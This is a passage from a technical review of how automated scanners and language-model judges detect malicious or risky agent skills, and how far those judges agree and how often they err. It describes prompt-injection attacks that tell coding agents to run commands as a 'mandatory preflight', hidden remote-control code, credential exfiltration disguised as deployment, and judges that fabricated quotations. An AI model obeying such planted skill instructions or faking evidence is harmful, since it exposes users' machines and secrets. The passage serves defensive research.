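Koc and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in what each scanner inspects. Suspicious verdicts usually concern broad authority or poor disclosure, which SkillSpector checks for. For 56.3% of the suspicious skills, it was the only scanner to raise a flag. Malicious verdicts mostly seem to rest on harmful code in bundled files, which antivirus engines detect. For the 50 malicious skills that no scanner flagged, ClawScan relied on other evidence, such as the skill's origin and moderation history.

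This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If SkillSpector only failed to detect the malware, it should still flag malicious skills about as often as clean ones, for their ordinary use of authority. At the rate for clean skills, it would have flagged about 67 of the 206 malicious skills, but it flagged 14. Malicious skills may have short, bland instructions that leave the harmful work to a script. Some of the SkillSpector scans may also have failed, since a missing result looks the same as a pass in these figures. Measuring how well SkillSpector detects malicious skills would require separating these two possible causes.

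### When one model's advice feeds another's verdict

If suspicious and malicious verdicts are combined, the kappa calculated from the counts is 0.40 between SkillSpector and ClawScan, compared with about 0.10 for each of the other scanners. SkillSpector appears to be by far the best of the three at predicting the registry's decision, but ClawScan's verdict does not necessarily show which scanner was right.

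But ClawScan's model, GPT-5.5, reads SkillSpector's findings before giving its verdict. Suppose SkillSpector misreads "never upload the user's files" as an instruction to upload them and reports data exfiltration. If the report leads GPT-5.5 to look for a problem and mark the skill as suspicious, the verdict will appear to confirm a finding that influenced it.

SkillSpector and ClawScan both consider authority and disclosure, so they should agree more with each other than with an antivirus service, even if ClawScan never saw SkillSpector's findings. ClawScan also passed 41% of the skills that SkillSpector flagged, so it doesn't simply copy SkillSpector's verdicts. The published data can't show whether seeing the findings increases agreement. A direct test would run ClawScan on the same skills with and without them and count the verdicts that change.

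This objection applies less to the low agreement among the scanners. Koc and colleagues chose to study disagreement because, they argue, a shared mechanism could inflate agreement but not disagreement.

### What happens to flags in context

A flagged skill may seem less risky when viewed alongside the project it belongs to. For *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills from GitHub and three marketplaces. They gathered the marketplaces' own scan results and added two more judges, a Cisco scanner and GPT-5.3.

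The share of skills flagged depended heavily on the scanner. On ClawHub, it ranged from 16.7% for Cisco's scanner to 41.9% for the registry's own. On Skills.sh, a marketplace that lists skills hosted on GitHub, it ranged from 3.8% for the security company Socket to 27.3% for GPT-5.3. VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned, but Koc and colleagues later found that it flagged 8.0% among completed scans. The registry had roughly quadrupled in size by then, and the two studies may have counted failures differently, so the gap has no single clear cause.

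Five scanners had all examined the same 27,111 skills on Skills.sh:

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| None | 18,709 |
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| Five | 33 |

These counts give an alpha of 0.12, which is higher than ClawHub's but still far too low for the scanners to be interchangeable.

Holzbauer and colleagues show that responding to such disagreement by acting on any flag quickly inflates the apparent risk. At least one of the marketplace's scanners flagged 19.3% of the skills on Skills.sh, but 45.9% of the repositories contained at least one flagged skill. That share rose to 61.4% among repositories whose skills had more than 1,000 installs. A repository with many skills has more chances to trigger a false alarm.

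One could instead trust a flag only when two scanners agree. Holzbauer and colleagues examined 2,887 cases in which GPT-5.3 had flagged a skill and Cisco's scanner had rated it high or critical. A language model compared each skill with its repository, using up to 200 lines from SKILL.md and the README and excerpts from up to three other files. It assessed whether the skill fitted the project's purpose, documentation and code, and whether the repository looked malicious. Only 15 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious.

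This suggests that two scanners can easily raise the same false alarm, especially if neither sees the surrounding project. A skill that runs deployment commands may look dangerous on its own but ordinary inside a deployment tool. The check cost about one US cent per case, so registries could afford to run it.

However, the result doesn't mean that 99.5% of the flags were wrong. In all 15 cases, the skill fitted its project but the repository looked suspicious, so the count could miss a malicious skill added to a respectable project. An attacker can also write a README that matches the skill, as Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge. A good fit mainly shows that a skill's behaviour serves its purpose, not that the skill uses only the authority it needs.

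As a human check, two researchers reviewed only 18 repositories, chosen at random from the flagged set, and judged all of them harmless. Even if 15% of the flagged repositories had been malicious, a sample of that size would have contained none about one time in twenty. The study gives good reason to distrust isolated flags, but 0.52% is not a reliable estimate of how many flagged skills are dangerous.

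### Three judges with different thresholds

The scanners on a registry use different evidence and assess different questions, so a panel of language models given the same text and prompt is a cleaner test of agreement between judges. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) used such a panel in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* to study how agents respond to malicious skills.

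The researchers started with 471 real attack commands and had six language models write harmless-sounding descriptions for them. Each of the resulting 2,826 skill files contained an instruction to run the command as a "mandatory preflight" step before other work. Two coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, then had to build a small web application in a repository that contained one of these files. Three small open-weight models read the 5,629 usable transcripts and decided whether the agent had run the command or said that it would.

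The judges therefore labelled the agent's response, not the skill. Every skill was malicious by design, so the study doesn't show whether these judges could pick out a malicious skill on a registry.

A judge that found an attack successful had to quote a supporting line from the transcript, and a program rejected the finding if the quotation was not there. This check was needed because one judge had invented quotations for most of the successes it claimed in early runs. The next table shows the share of runs in which each judge found that the attack had succeeded. The last row is calculated from the published counts.

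| | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 96.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.5% | 72.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.8% | 22.4% |
| Majority vote | 95.5% | 71.6% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.51 | −0.06 |
| Highest kappa possible at these rates | 0.51 | −0.04 |

Qwen Code's measured rate of giving in to the attacks was 22.4% with one judge and 94.8% with another. Yang, Fu and colleagues attribute the gap to how the agents write. Gemini CLI usually states plainly that it will run the preflight command, while Qwen Code often mentions the command and then moves on to the web application without committing to run it.

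On Qwen Code, the judges seem to have ranked the transcripts in nearly the same order but used different thresholds for flagging them, much like the two pilots in Brooker's study. The paper describes their agreement as no better than chance. Given how many runs each judge flagged, however, kappa could be at most −0.04, and would reach that value only if Gemma flagged every run that Mistral flagged and Llama flagged every run that Gemma flagged. The reported kappa is so close to this maximum that Gemma and Llama must each have flagged at least about 97% of the runs that Mistral flagged. A rule about whether mentioning the command counts as a commitment might have removed much of the disagreement.

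When three judges differ only in strictness, the majority verdict is the middle judge's verdict. Here the middle judge is Gemma, whose rate is within one percentage point of the majority's for both agents. Replacing Llama with a second model as cautious as Mistral could have lowered the majority figure for Qwen Code towards 22%, even with the same transcripts.

The middle judge happened to be close to the human standard. One of the researchers labelled 220 transcripts on which the judges had split, without seeing their votes. The majority vote matched these labels with a kappa of 0.85 for Qwen Code and 0.83 for Gemini CLI. Judges on a panel can therefore agree very little with one another and still produce an accurate majority vote. However, these figures depend on one person's reading of the definition.

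The researchers also tried a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, as a tie-breaker. Its kappa with the human labels for Qwen Code was only 0.59, because it tended to judge what finally happened instead of what the agent had said it would do. The difference matters here because the researchers could confirm the command's execution in only one of the 5,629 runs. Most runs ended at a two-minute limit.

All three judges can make the same mistake, so unanimous verdicts can also be wrong. Yang, Fu and colleagues nevertheless concentrated on split votes, reasoning that every error must be among them. Their spot-check found an error in one of ten unanimous verdicts on Qwen Code and in none of ten on Gemini CLI. Their human-based estimate for Qwen Code, 70.9% with an interval of 65.6% to 75.7%, treats all unanimous verdicts as correct, so the interval understates the uncertainty.

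### Five judges and a narrower question

Judges can agree closely when the question is narrow. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026) asked five models from different companies to classify 3,133 requests, most of them harmful or related to hacking. The judges had to decide whether each request was for working code ("write a keylogger") or only for information ("explain how keyloggers work"). Fleiss' kappa was 0.876, and all five judges agreed on 69.3% of the requests.

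The prompt made the task easier by giving eight worked examples and allowing only two answers. In a pilot that allowed four answers, including "mixed" and "unclear", the judges agreed less, mostly because of the "mixed" label. Allowing only two answers suited the study's purpose, but forcing a choice hid the uncertain cases.

The overall kappa also depends on the mix of requests, which came from four existing collections:

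| Collection | Requests | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| RMCBench | 473 | −0.001 |
| MalwareBench | 320 | 1.000 |
| CySecBench | 1,820 | 0.775 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.942 |

The majority label was "code" for every RMCBench request, so chance agreement was already close to 100%. Young and Moody explain that the kappa near zero therefore doesn't indicate disagreement. They report perfect agreement for MalwareBench because all five judges answered "code" every time, though kappa is strictly undefined there because the formula divides zero by zero. CySecBench contains most of the difficult cases, and its kappa of 0.775 is more informative about the judges than the overall figure. Adding collections in which nearly every request asks for code raises the overall kappa, because it makes the two labels more evenly balanced and supplies many easy agreements.

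The main figure also leaves out 645 requests, about a fifth of the total, for which at least one judge returned an error or an unreadable answer. Gemini 3 Flash failed on 430 requests and GLM-5 on only one, so the labels may not be missing at random.

The study has no human labels to check the models' judgments against. Young and Moody argue that models from different companies are unlikely to share a bias. Yet the two models that agreed most, with a kappa of 0.942, were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. They may agree because the question is clear or because they make the same mistakes, and a human-labelled sample would show which.

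### Judges that don't read the evidence

Some disagreement arises simply because judges label different things. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with 263 risky skills from public marketplaces. After each run, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini examined the agent's response and the files it had produced. It then labelled the agent's behaviour, recording whether the agent had attempted a dangerous action, warned the user and completed the task.

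To test how much the choice of judge mattered, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge some of the same runs as GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, covering 124 skills whose risk depended on context, such as whether the user had authorised an outside service. On whether the agent had acted dangerously, Haiku agreed with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini in 89.0% of cases and Gemini in 78.5%. Given how often each judge found danger, these figures correspond to kappas of very roughly 0.75 and 0.5. Agreement was lower on whether the agent had recognised the risk, at 79.8% for Haiku and 66.8% for Gemini, and nearly complete on whether it had finished the task.

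The next table shows how often each judge found that an agent had acted dangerously, with one column for each model that ran the agent:

| Judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | GLM 5.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 41.1% | 37.1% | 33.1% | 28.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.7% | 33.9% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.1% | 39.5% | 21.8% | 21.8% |

All three judges ranked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as more dangerous than the other two models, but the GPT and Gemini judges each ranked the other company's model as the most dangerous. This could mean that judges favour models from their own company, but each gap is only five to eight runs. The broad ranking seems more reliable than any single percentage.

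When Liu, Hui and colleagues reviewed the disagreements, they found that Claude Haiku often didn't count a dangerous attempt because the test environment had blocked it, although the prompt said that attempts counted. Gemini 3 Flash often didn't look at the evidence. It opened no files in 64.5% of its completed judgements and relied on the prompt and a description of the task. Its agreement with the main judge was substantially higher when it used its tools. A registry whose judge has to open a skill's files should therefore record which files the judge opened, and treat the verdict as missing if it opened none.

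The review supported the researchers' choice of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini as the main judge. But it covered only cases where the judges disagreed, so it could not reveal errors that all three shared.

### Why models make the same mistakes

The case for a panel rests on the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If voters are each right more often than wrong and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the number of voters grows. Three judges that each err independently on 10% of skills would produce a wrong majority on 2.8%. If they all err on the same skills, the majority is still wrong on 10%.

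The assumption of independence may not hold for language models because they are trained on similar text. If most of the security writing in that text links session tokens with theft, models from several companies might all misjudge the note-syncing skill, and adding another model trained on similar text would not help.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel provides. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. For each pair of models, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models err on exactly the same items. The average correlation, r, was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an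 effective number of votes for a panel of k judges:

```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)
                = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)
                = 2.2
```

Under this formula, no panel with the same average correlation could exceed about 2.6 effective votes, however many judges it had. The nine models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456.

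Choosing judges from different companies lowered the correlation between them only slightly. The average was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different companies.

People often disagreed about the items, so a model that departed from the majority was not always wrong. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of votes was still only 2.7. It was 2.0 on a separate task in which models chose the better of two answers. Kohli tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

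However, there is no strong reason to expect improvement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to make more similar errors. It also found that two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

Models also tend to make the same errors in other fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

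These studies show that models share errors, but they don't establish that shared training is the cause. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates and lists three possible causes: similar training text, misleading questions and mistakes in the answer key. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the key's answers, too few to explain most of the shared error. The study also found that the random variation between repeated runs of one model was independent. Running the same judge many times can therefore average out its random variation, but the errors it shares with other models remain.

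None of the studies of correlated errors tested judges on skills. Their findings are compatible with the *INFUSE* result described earlier, in which a majority vote of three models matched human labels far better than GPT-4o-mini did alone. A panel often beats a weak or average judge because it cancels out individual quirks, whereas Kohli compared the panel with its best member. A registry can identify the best member only if it has human-labelled skills. Without them, a panel is a reasonable safeguard against choosing a bad judge, as long as nobody treats nine matching votes as nine separate confirmations.

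Disagreement within a panel is still useful for choosing which items people should review. In Kohli's main test, the models disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, including about 250 of the 280 where the majority vote was wrong. On the other 29 or so, all nine models agreed on the wrong answer, which would almost never happen if the judges were independent.

The balance could be very different on a registry, where judges probably agree that most skills are harmless. Suppose a panel unanimously passes 60,000 skills and is wrong about 0.5% of them. Nobody would have a reason to check those 300 risky skills. Human reviewers therefore need to read a random sample of the unanimous passes as well as the disputed cases. The sample has to be large, because reviewers would find only about one error in every 200 passes they read.

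## How judges perform against labelled skills

To find out how often a judge is wrong, rather than how often it disagrees with other judges, researchers need skills already labelled as risky or harmless. They can then measure the judge's sensitivity (the share of risky skills it flags) and its specificity (the share of harmless skills it passes). Published sensitivities for skill judges range from about 30% to 100%, and much of that variation comes from how researchers chose and labelled the skills.

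### An audit of ClawHub's scanners

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) audited three scanners whose results ClawHub attaches to its skills: VirusTotal, a static analyser and a language-model scanner. They started with the 61,990 skills that had a usable verdict from all three in June 2026. To ensure that human reviewers read the same files the scanners had judged, they kept only skills whose latest version matched, file by file, a copy archived in March. This left 276 skills, and at least one scanner had flagged 122 of them.

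Xiong and Zhang drew a stratified sample of 180 of these skills, 80 flagged and 100 unflagged. They grouped the flagged skills by which combination of scanners had flagged them, and the unflagged ones by how much privileged access their text seemed to request. They sampled at least one skill from every group and weighted the results by group size, so the results describe all 276 skills.

Two annotators, one with seven years of experience and one with five, labelled the 180 skills separately without seeing the scanners' results. They flagged a skill if it showed a definite concern, for example about privacy or money, that warranted human review, which is a much lower threshold than malice. They did not flag a skill just for having access to sensitive data or commands if its purpose, disclosure and safeguards looked adequate. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on 69 flags and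 111 passes.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% (52.86–70.17) | 81.28% (76.07–86.71) | 67.40% (56.14–78.15) |
| Static analysis | 21.67% (16.53–27.27) | 95.38% (91.97–98.55) | 74.84% (57.25–91.94) |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19.44–31.08) | 84.54% (80.95–87.72) | 50.74% (38.92–62.55) |

The brackets give 95% bootstrap intervals. Together, the rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved a flag. The language model found about 65 of these, missed 42 and raised 32 false alarms. VirusTotal did much worse, but it looks for known malware, and many of the annotators' concerns were probably about other problems.

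No scanner flagged the remaining 154 skills, but the annotators' labels imply that about 37 of them (24.16%) deserved a flag. A registry that acted on a flag from any of the three scanners would find about 70 of the 107 skills that deserved one, only five more than with the language model alone. Its false alarms would rise from about 32 to 52.

Xiong and Zhang do not name the product behind the language-model scanner, but the two obvious candidates are SkillSpector and ClawScan, the registry's own judge. The scanner flagged a little over a third of the registry in June. In the data that Koc and colleagues collected three weeks earlier, ClawScan had flagged 38% of skills and SkillSpector 49%, which suggests that the scanner was ClawScan. But the scanner in the audit labelled only one skill malicious, whereas ClawScan had labelled 206. The match is therefore uncertain, and attributing these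 error rates to a particular model and prompt would be unsafe.

The paper also omits how often the annotators agreed before their discussion. If they often disagreed at first, as Brooker's pilots did, another pair of experts might have settled on different labels, which would have changed the scanners' scores. The intervals in the table don't allow for this, because they treat the final labels as correct. Xiong and Zhang kept the original labels, so they could still publish the initial agreement rate.

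The 276 skills are also an unusual group because none had changed since March. The audit's rates imply that VirusTotal flagged about 19% of them, compared with about 8% of the whole registry. Xiong and Zhang rightly claim their rates only for these 276 skills. Even so, this is the most informative test of ClawHub's scanners so far, because the skills are real, the annotators worked blind and the sample includes skills that every scanner passed.

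### A perfect score on 100 skills

*SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for a judge that reads a skill's instructions, scripts and configuration and classifies it as benign, suspicious or malicious. On 78 malicious and 22 benign skills from ClawHub, the judge flagged every malicious skill and none of the benign ones.

A perfect score on a small sample is compatible with a fair number of errors. A Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. When a judge makes no mistakes on n skills, the lower end of the 95% interval is n / (n + 3.84):

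```
sensitivity: 78 / (78 + 3.84) = 0.95
specificity: 22 / (22 + 3.84) = 0.85
```

The judge might therefore miss almost 5% of malicious skills and flag almost 15% of harmless ones. Hossain and colleagues report these bounds and accept that a test on 100 skills cannot prove that the judge makes no errors. By the same formula, a judge would have to assess about 380 harmless skills without flagging any to show that its false alarm rate is below 1%, and about 3,800 to show that it is below 0.1%.

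Even these bounds assume that the researchers sampled skills at random from the population of interest. According to the companion paper that supplied the test, *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026), they chose categories deliberately, mixing everyday tools with ones that attackers favour, such as imitations of ClawHub's own software.

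The score is also generous because it counts suspicious verdicts as detections. The judge called 72 of the 78 malicious skills suspicious and only six malicious. A registry that blocked only skills judged malicious would stop 8% of the attacks. That figure is a little unfair to the judge, since a malicious verdict required proof from running the skill in a sandbox and the researchers ran only ten skills. But a suspicious verdict can mean little more than poor disclosure, so a judge that gives it freely will catch most attacks.

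It is also unclear who labelled the 78 skills malicious. The companion paper calls them confirmed malicious, but also says that ClawHub's review had labelled the whole collection as malicious, suspicious or benign. Yet ClawHub's scanner flagged fewer than 30 of the 78 in the same test, so most of the labels must have come from somewhere else.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. *SkillVetBench* gives the judge a precision of 0.96, although a judge with no false alarms has a precision of 1. That value and the rival scanners' scores beside it match the companion paper's results for the 27 command-injection skills alone, so the claim that the best rival, SkillSieve, missed 15% of malicious skills applies only to those 27. The companion paper gives SkillSieve's verdicts on 69 malicious skills, and SkillSieve missed 13 of them (19%).

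The choice of model matters far more than the perfect score suggests. Hossain and colleagues ran their system with four models on the same collection, in which 78 of the 100 skills are malicious. Qwen2.5-32B judged 95% of the skills vulnerable, Llama-3.1-7B 78%, Llama-3.2-3B 43% and Mixtral-8x7B 35%. With rates this different, the perfect score can't describe all four models. If the percentages refer to all 100 skills, Qwen must have flagged at least 17 harmless ones and Mixtral must have missed at least 43 malicious ones. The researchers recommend combining several judges, which is sensible.

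### Real attacks and constructed ones

In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) tested a judge on more skills and published its errors for each source. Their system, BIV, compares a skill's declared behaviour with its actual behaviour. Code analysers and a language model check for 29 capabilities, such as reading credentials or running shell commands, separately in the skill's description and in its code and instructions. A judge then reads the skill together with this evidence. If the evidence reaches a set level of risk, a rule marks the skill malicious even when the judge classifies it as safe.

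One real skill was described as a presentation editor, but one line in a long JavaScript file contained disguised code that gave an outside computer control of the user's machine. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the skill as safe with a confidence of 0.82, even though it had been given BIV's evidence. The rule overturned that verdict because the code decoded hidden text and then ran it.

The test set contained 906 skills, 404 of them malicious. Only 44 of those 404 came from real marketplaces. Wu and colleagues made the other 360 with Skill-Inject and SkillJect, two published methods for planting attacks in ordinary skills. For comparison, they had the same Opus model audit each skill in a single pass without BIV's evidence or rule.

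| Source | Malicious | Harmless | Found by the judge alone | Found by BIV | F1, judge alone | F1, BIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real marketplaces | 44 | 410 | 14 (32%) | 28 (64%) | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Skill-Inject | 160 | 42 | 138 (86%) | 155 (97%) | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| SkillJect | 200 | 50 | 126 (63%) | 192 (96%) | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| All | 404 | 502 | 278 (69%) | 375 (93%) | 0.81 | 0.95 |

BIV found more attacks from every source. Its false alarms rose from 3 to 11 among the 502 harmless skills, which seems a modest drawback. The improvement comes from the evidence and the rule together, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

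The overall F1 of 0.95 mostly reflects performance on constructed attacks, which make up 89% of the malicious skills. BIV missed 13 of the 360 constructed attacks but 16 of the 44 real ones. With so few real attacks, its sensitivity to them could plausibly be between 49% and 76%, but even the top of that range is well below the 96–97% for constructed attacks.

Wu and colleagues also tried five models as BIV's judge. Overall F1 was similar for the top three, at 0.949 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.946 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.940 for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.889 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.882. The models differed much more on the 44 real attacks, of which Sonnet found 38, Opus 28 and Gemini 3 Pro 24. Someone choosing a judge by overall F1 would pick Opus, which might miss many more real attacks than Sonnet. However, these are single runs on few skills, and Wu and colleagues treat the models'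 ranking on the real attacks as weak evidence.

*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop for a system that gathers evidence from a skill before a compact model judges it. Its F1 was 0.966 on one test set and 0.905 on another, but 0.807 on MaliciousAgentSkillsBench, which contains skills from real registries whose malicious behaviour researchers had confirmed. Wu and colleagues took their 44 real attacks from the same collection. F1 also depends on the mix of skills in each set, so the difficulty of spotting the attacks does not explain the whole difference.

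### Why test sets flatter judges

Constructed attacks are probably easier to find than real ones because the attack does not fit the rest of the skill. Wu and colleagues made their Skill-Inject attacks by adding a single line to an existing skill. A real attacker can design the whole skill around the theft. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a skill whose stated purpose is to prepare a project for deployment. It collects every file likely to contain passwords or keys and uploads them to "team shared storage". Each step fits the stated purpose, so a judge that looks for something out of place may find nothing.

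Constructed attacks can still be hard to detect. In the same study, a DeepSeek judge that read every part of 21 injected skills found only 10 of them. Opus on its own also missed more than a third of the SkillJect attacks. A constructed test can therefore show that a judge is weak, but a good score on one is poor evidence that the judge will find real attacks.

The balance of classes affects F1 even if the judge's error rates stay the same. In the BIV test, attacks made up about 10% of the real set and 80% of the SkillJect set. On the real set, BIV found 64% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 2.4% of harmless skills, for an F1 of 0.68. With the same error rates on SkillJect's mix of 200 malicious and 50 harmless skills, its F1 would have been 0.77. About a third of the gap between 0.68 and its SkillJect score of 0.98 therefore comes from the mix, and the rest from the judge's lower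 error rates on constructed attacks. At the same error rates, precision would be lower on a registry, where malicious skills are far rarer than in any of these tests.

Near-duplicates make a test look larger than it is. The 160 Skill-Inject attacks use only 48 different injected instructions, and the 200 SkillJect attacks combine 50 skills with four types of attack. Wu and colleagues removed skills with identical SKILL.md files, but this doesn't remove different skills that carry the same attack. A judge that recognises an injected instruction once will probably recognise it again, so detecting all 160 attacks is weaker evidence than detecting 160 unrelated ones. Real collections have the same problem. Etteib and colleagues traced 19 skills, published under apparently unrelated names, to five groups that shared attackers' servers or other infrastructure.

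Researchers also remove skills whose labels they doubt. MaliciousAgentSkillsBench lists 157 malicious skills, but Wu and colleagues could retrieve only 56 because the rest had disappeared from their original locations. They dropped 12 of the 56 as possible labelling mistakes, because running the skills and reading their files revealed nothing malicious. This was reasonable, but a skill may attack only under conditions that a test run doesn't meet. If all 12 were malicious and BIV missed them, its sensitivity would fall from 64% to 50%. The skills that couldn't be retrieved could instead make the measured sensitivity too low, since marketplaces may have deleted the most obvious attacks first and left the harder ones for the test.

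Exclusions have a larger effect in the study by Etteib and colleagues. Their system uses a small language model to find the parts of a skill that receive the most attention (the weights a model gives to different words). A DeepSeek judge then reads only the top five parts. A second method gave the same judge the full text of each skill. The system scanned 134,934 skills, and two of the researchers reviewed 359 that either method had flagged.

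| Result of the review | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious | 131 |
| Offensive or dual-use security tools | 80 |
| False alarms | 27 |
| Still disputed | 121 |

The reported precision of 83% is 131 / (131 + 27). It leaves out the 80 security tools and the 121 disputed skills, which make up more than half of the reviewed flags. Excluding the security tools is reasonable, because they may be dangerous without attacking their user. The disputed skills are harder to exclude, because a registry would have to decide what to do with each one. Precision would be 47% if all the disputed skills were false alarms and 90% if all were malicious. The paper does not report the reviewers' kappa, but 121 unsettled cases out of 359 suggest that the reviewers often disagreed.

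Sensitivity is even harder to measure in this study. The system found 109 of the 131 confirmed malicious skills, or 83%. But all 131 entered the review because at least one of the two methods had flagged them, so the 83% doesn't account for attacks that both methods missed. In the laboratory, where the researchers had planted the attacks and so knew all of them, the system found only 11 of 21.

The same selection weakens the study's comparison with other scanners. On 78 of the reviewed skills, SkillSpector found 20% of the malicious ones, Cisco's scanner found 15%, and the new system found 95%. The sample contains attacks that the new system or its close relative had flagged, but none that only SkillSpector or Cisco's scanner would have found. The comparison therefore shows that those two scanners miss many attacks, but it doesn't establish that the new system misses few. A fair comparison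 would also draw skills at random from those that no method had flagged, as Xiong and Zhang did.

### Correcting estimates of how many skills are risky

An imperfect judge also distorts estimates of how common risky skills are. It misses some of them, which lowers the count, and flags harmless skills, which raises it. When most skills are harmless, even a low rate of false alarms can outweigh the misses:

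```
flagged share = sensitivity × true share
                + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)
```

If someone has measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity, rearranging the equation gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

```
true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1)
             / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

The best-known estimate for skills comes from Liu and colleagues' *Agent Skills in the Wild*, which found a vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. Correcting that estimate for errors requires error rates for the whole pipeline, not just the judge, because the judge never received the risky skills that earlier automated checks had passed as safe.

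On the 200 skills with human labels, the pipeline's sensitivity was 82.5% and its precision was 86.7%. The correction needs specificity instead of precision, and its result depends heavily on the value:

| Specificity | Corrected share of vulnerable skills |
|---|---|
| 98% | 29.9% |
| 95% | 27.2% |
| 90% | 22.2% |
| 85% | 16.4% |

Calculating specificity from sensitivity and precision also requires knowing how many of the 200 skills were vulnerable. If vulnerable skills were as common among the 200 as in the full collection, specificity would be about 95% and the corrected share of vulnerable skills about 27%, close to the published figure, because the misses and false alarms would nearly cancel out. If half of the 200 were vulnerable, specificity would be about 87% and the corrected share about 19%, or roughly 2,000 fewer skills than the 8,100 or so the pipeline flagged.

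The correction is even more sensitive for rare findings. Liu and colleagues found high-severity patterns in 5.2% of skills. If their pipeline wrongly reported such a pattern in 5% of the skills without one, false alarms could account for nearly all of these findings. The pipeline's real error rate for severe patterns may be much lower, but we can't tell from a validation that combines all vulnerabilities.

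Correcting the 26.1% figure for the pipeline's mistakes would still not give an estimate of malicious skills, because the human labels use a broad definition that includes unfixed software dependencies.

The OpenClaw audit provides the specificity that the formula needs, at least for its 276 skills. The language-model scanner flagged about 35% of the registry. Correcting for the audit's sensitivity and specificity raises the estimated share of skills that deserve human review to 39%. Sampling error alone makes this estimate very uncertain. It would be 25% with sensitivity at the top of its interval and specificity at the bottom, and 56% with the reverse.

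The same calculation for VirusTotal gives a negative share, which is impossible. VirusTotal flagged about 8% of the registry, but in the audit it flagged more than 15% of the harmless skills. At that false-alarm rate, it should have flagged at least 15% of the registry even if every skill were harmless. Its error rates probably differ between the 276 unchanged skills and the rest of ClawHub. Error rates measured on one set of skills can't safely correct an estimate for another unless the two sets are similar. The language-model scanner's 39% also depends on that similarity, even though the figure looks plausible.

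## What happens when only the judge's prompt changes

A judge's error rates apply to the prompt they were measured with. If rewording the same definition of risk changes which skills the judge flags, some of its verdicts depend on phrasing. Researchers test for this by keeping the skills, the model and its settings the same, changing the prompt, and counting the verdicts that change.

The count measures unreliability only if the prompts mean the same thing. Changing "must not" to "is prohibited from" shouldn't change any verdict, because the rule is just as strict. But "should avoid" weakens the rule, so a judge that follows its instructions should then pass more items.

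### Separating wording from noise

A model may also change its verdict when it receives the same prompt twice, even at temperature zero. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, therefore subtract this background rate:

```
excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change under a rewrite
                   − share that change when the same prompt is rerun
```

The judges read a written safety policy and a record of what an agent had done, then labelled the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini changed about 8% of its verdicts when the researchers reworded the policy. But it also changed 6.8% when they reran the original policy, so the rewording accounts for only about one percentage point.

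The subtraction can also hide unstable ratings. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two wordings of the same question. One judge, a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. It repeated its own rating 63.0% of the time under the same prompt and 62.8% under a new wording. The difference is almost zero only because the ratings were already so unstable. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore interpret the difference only where a judge repeats at least 90% of its labels.

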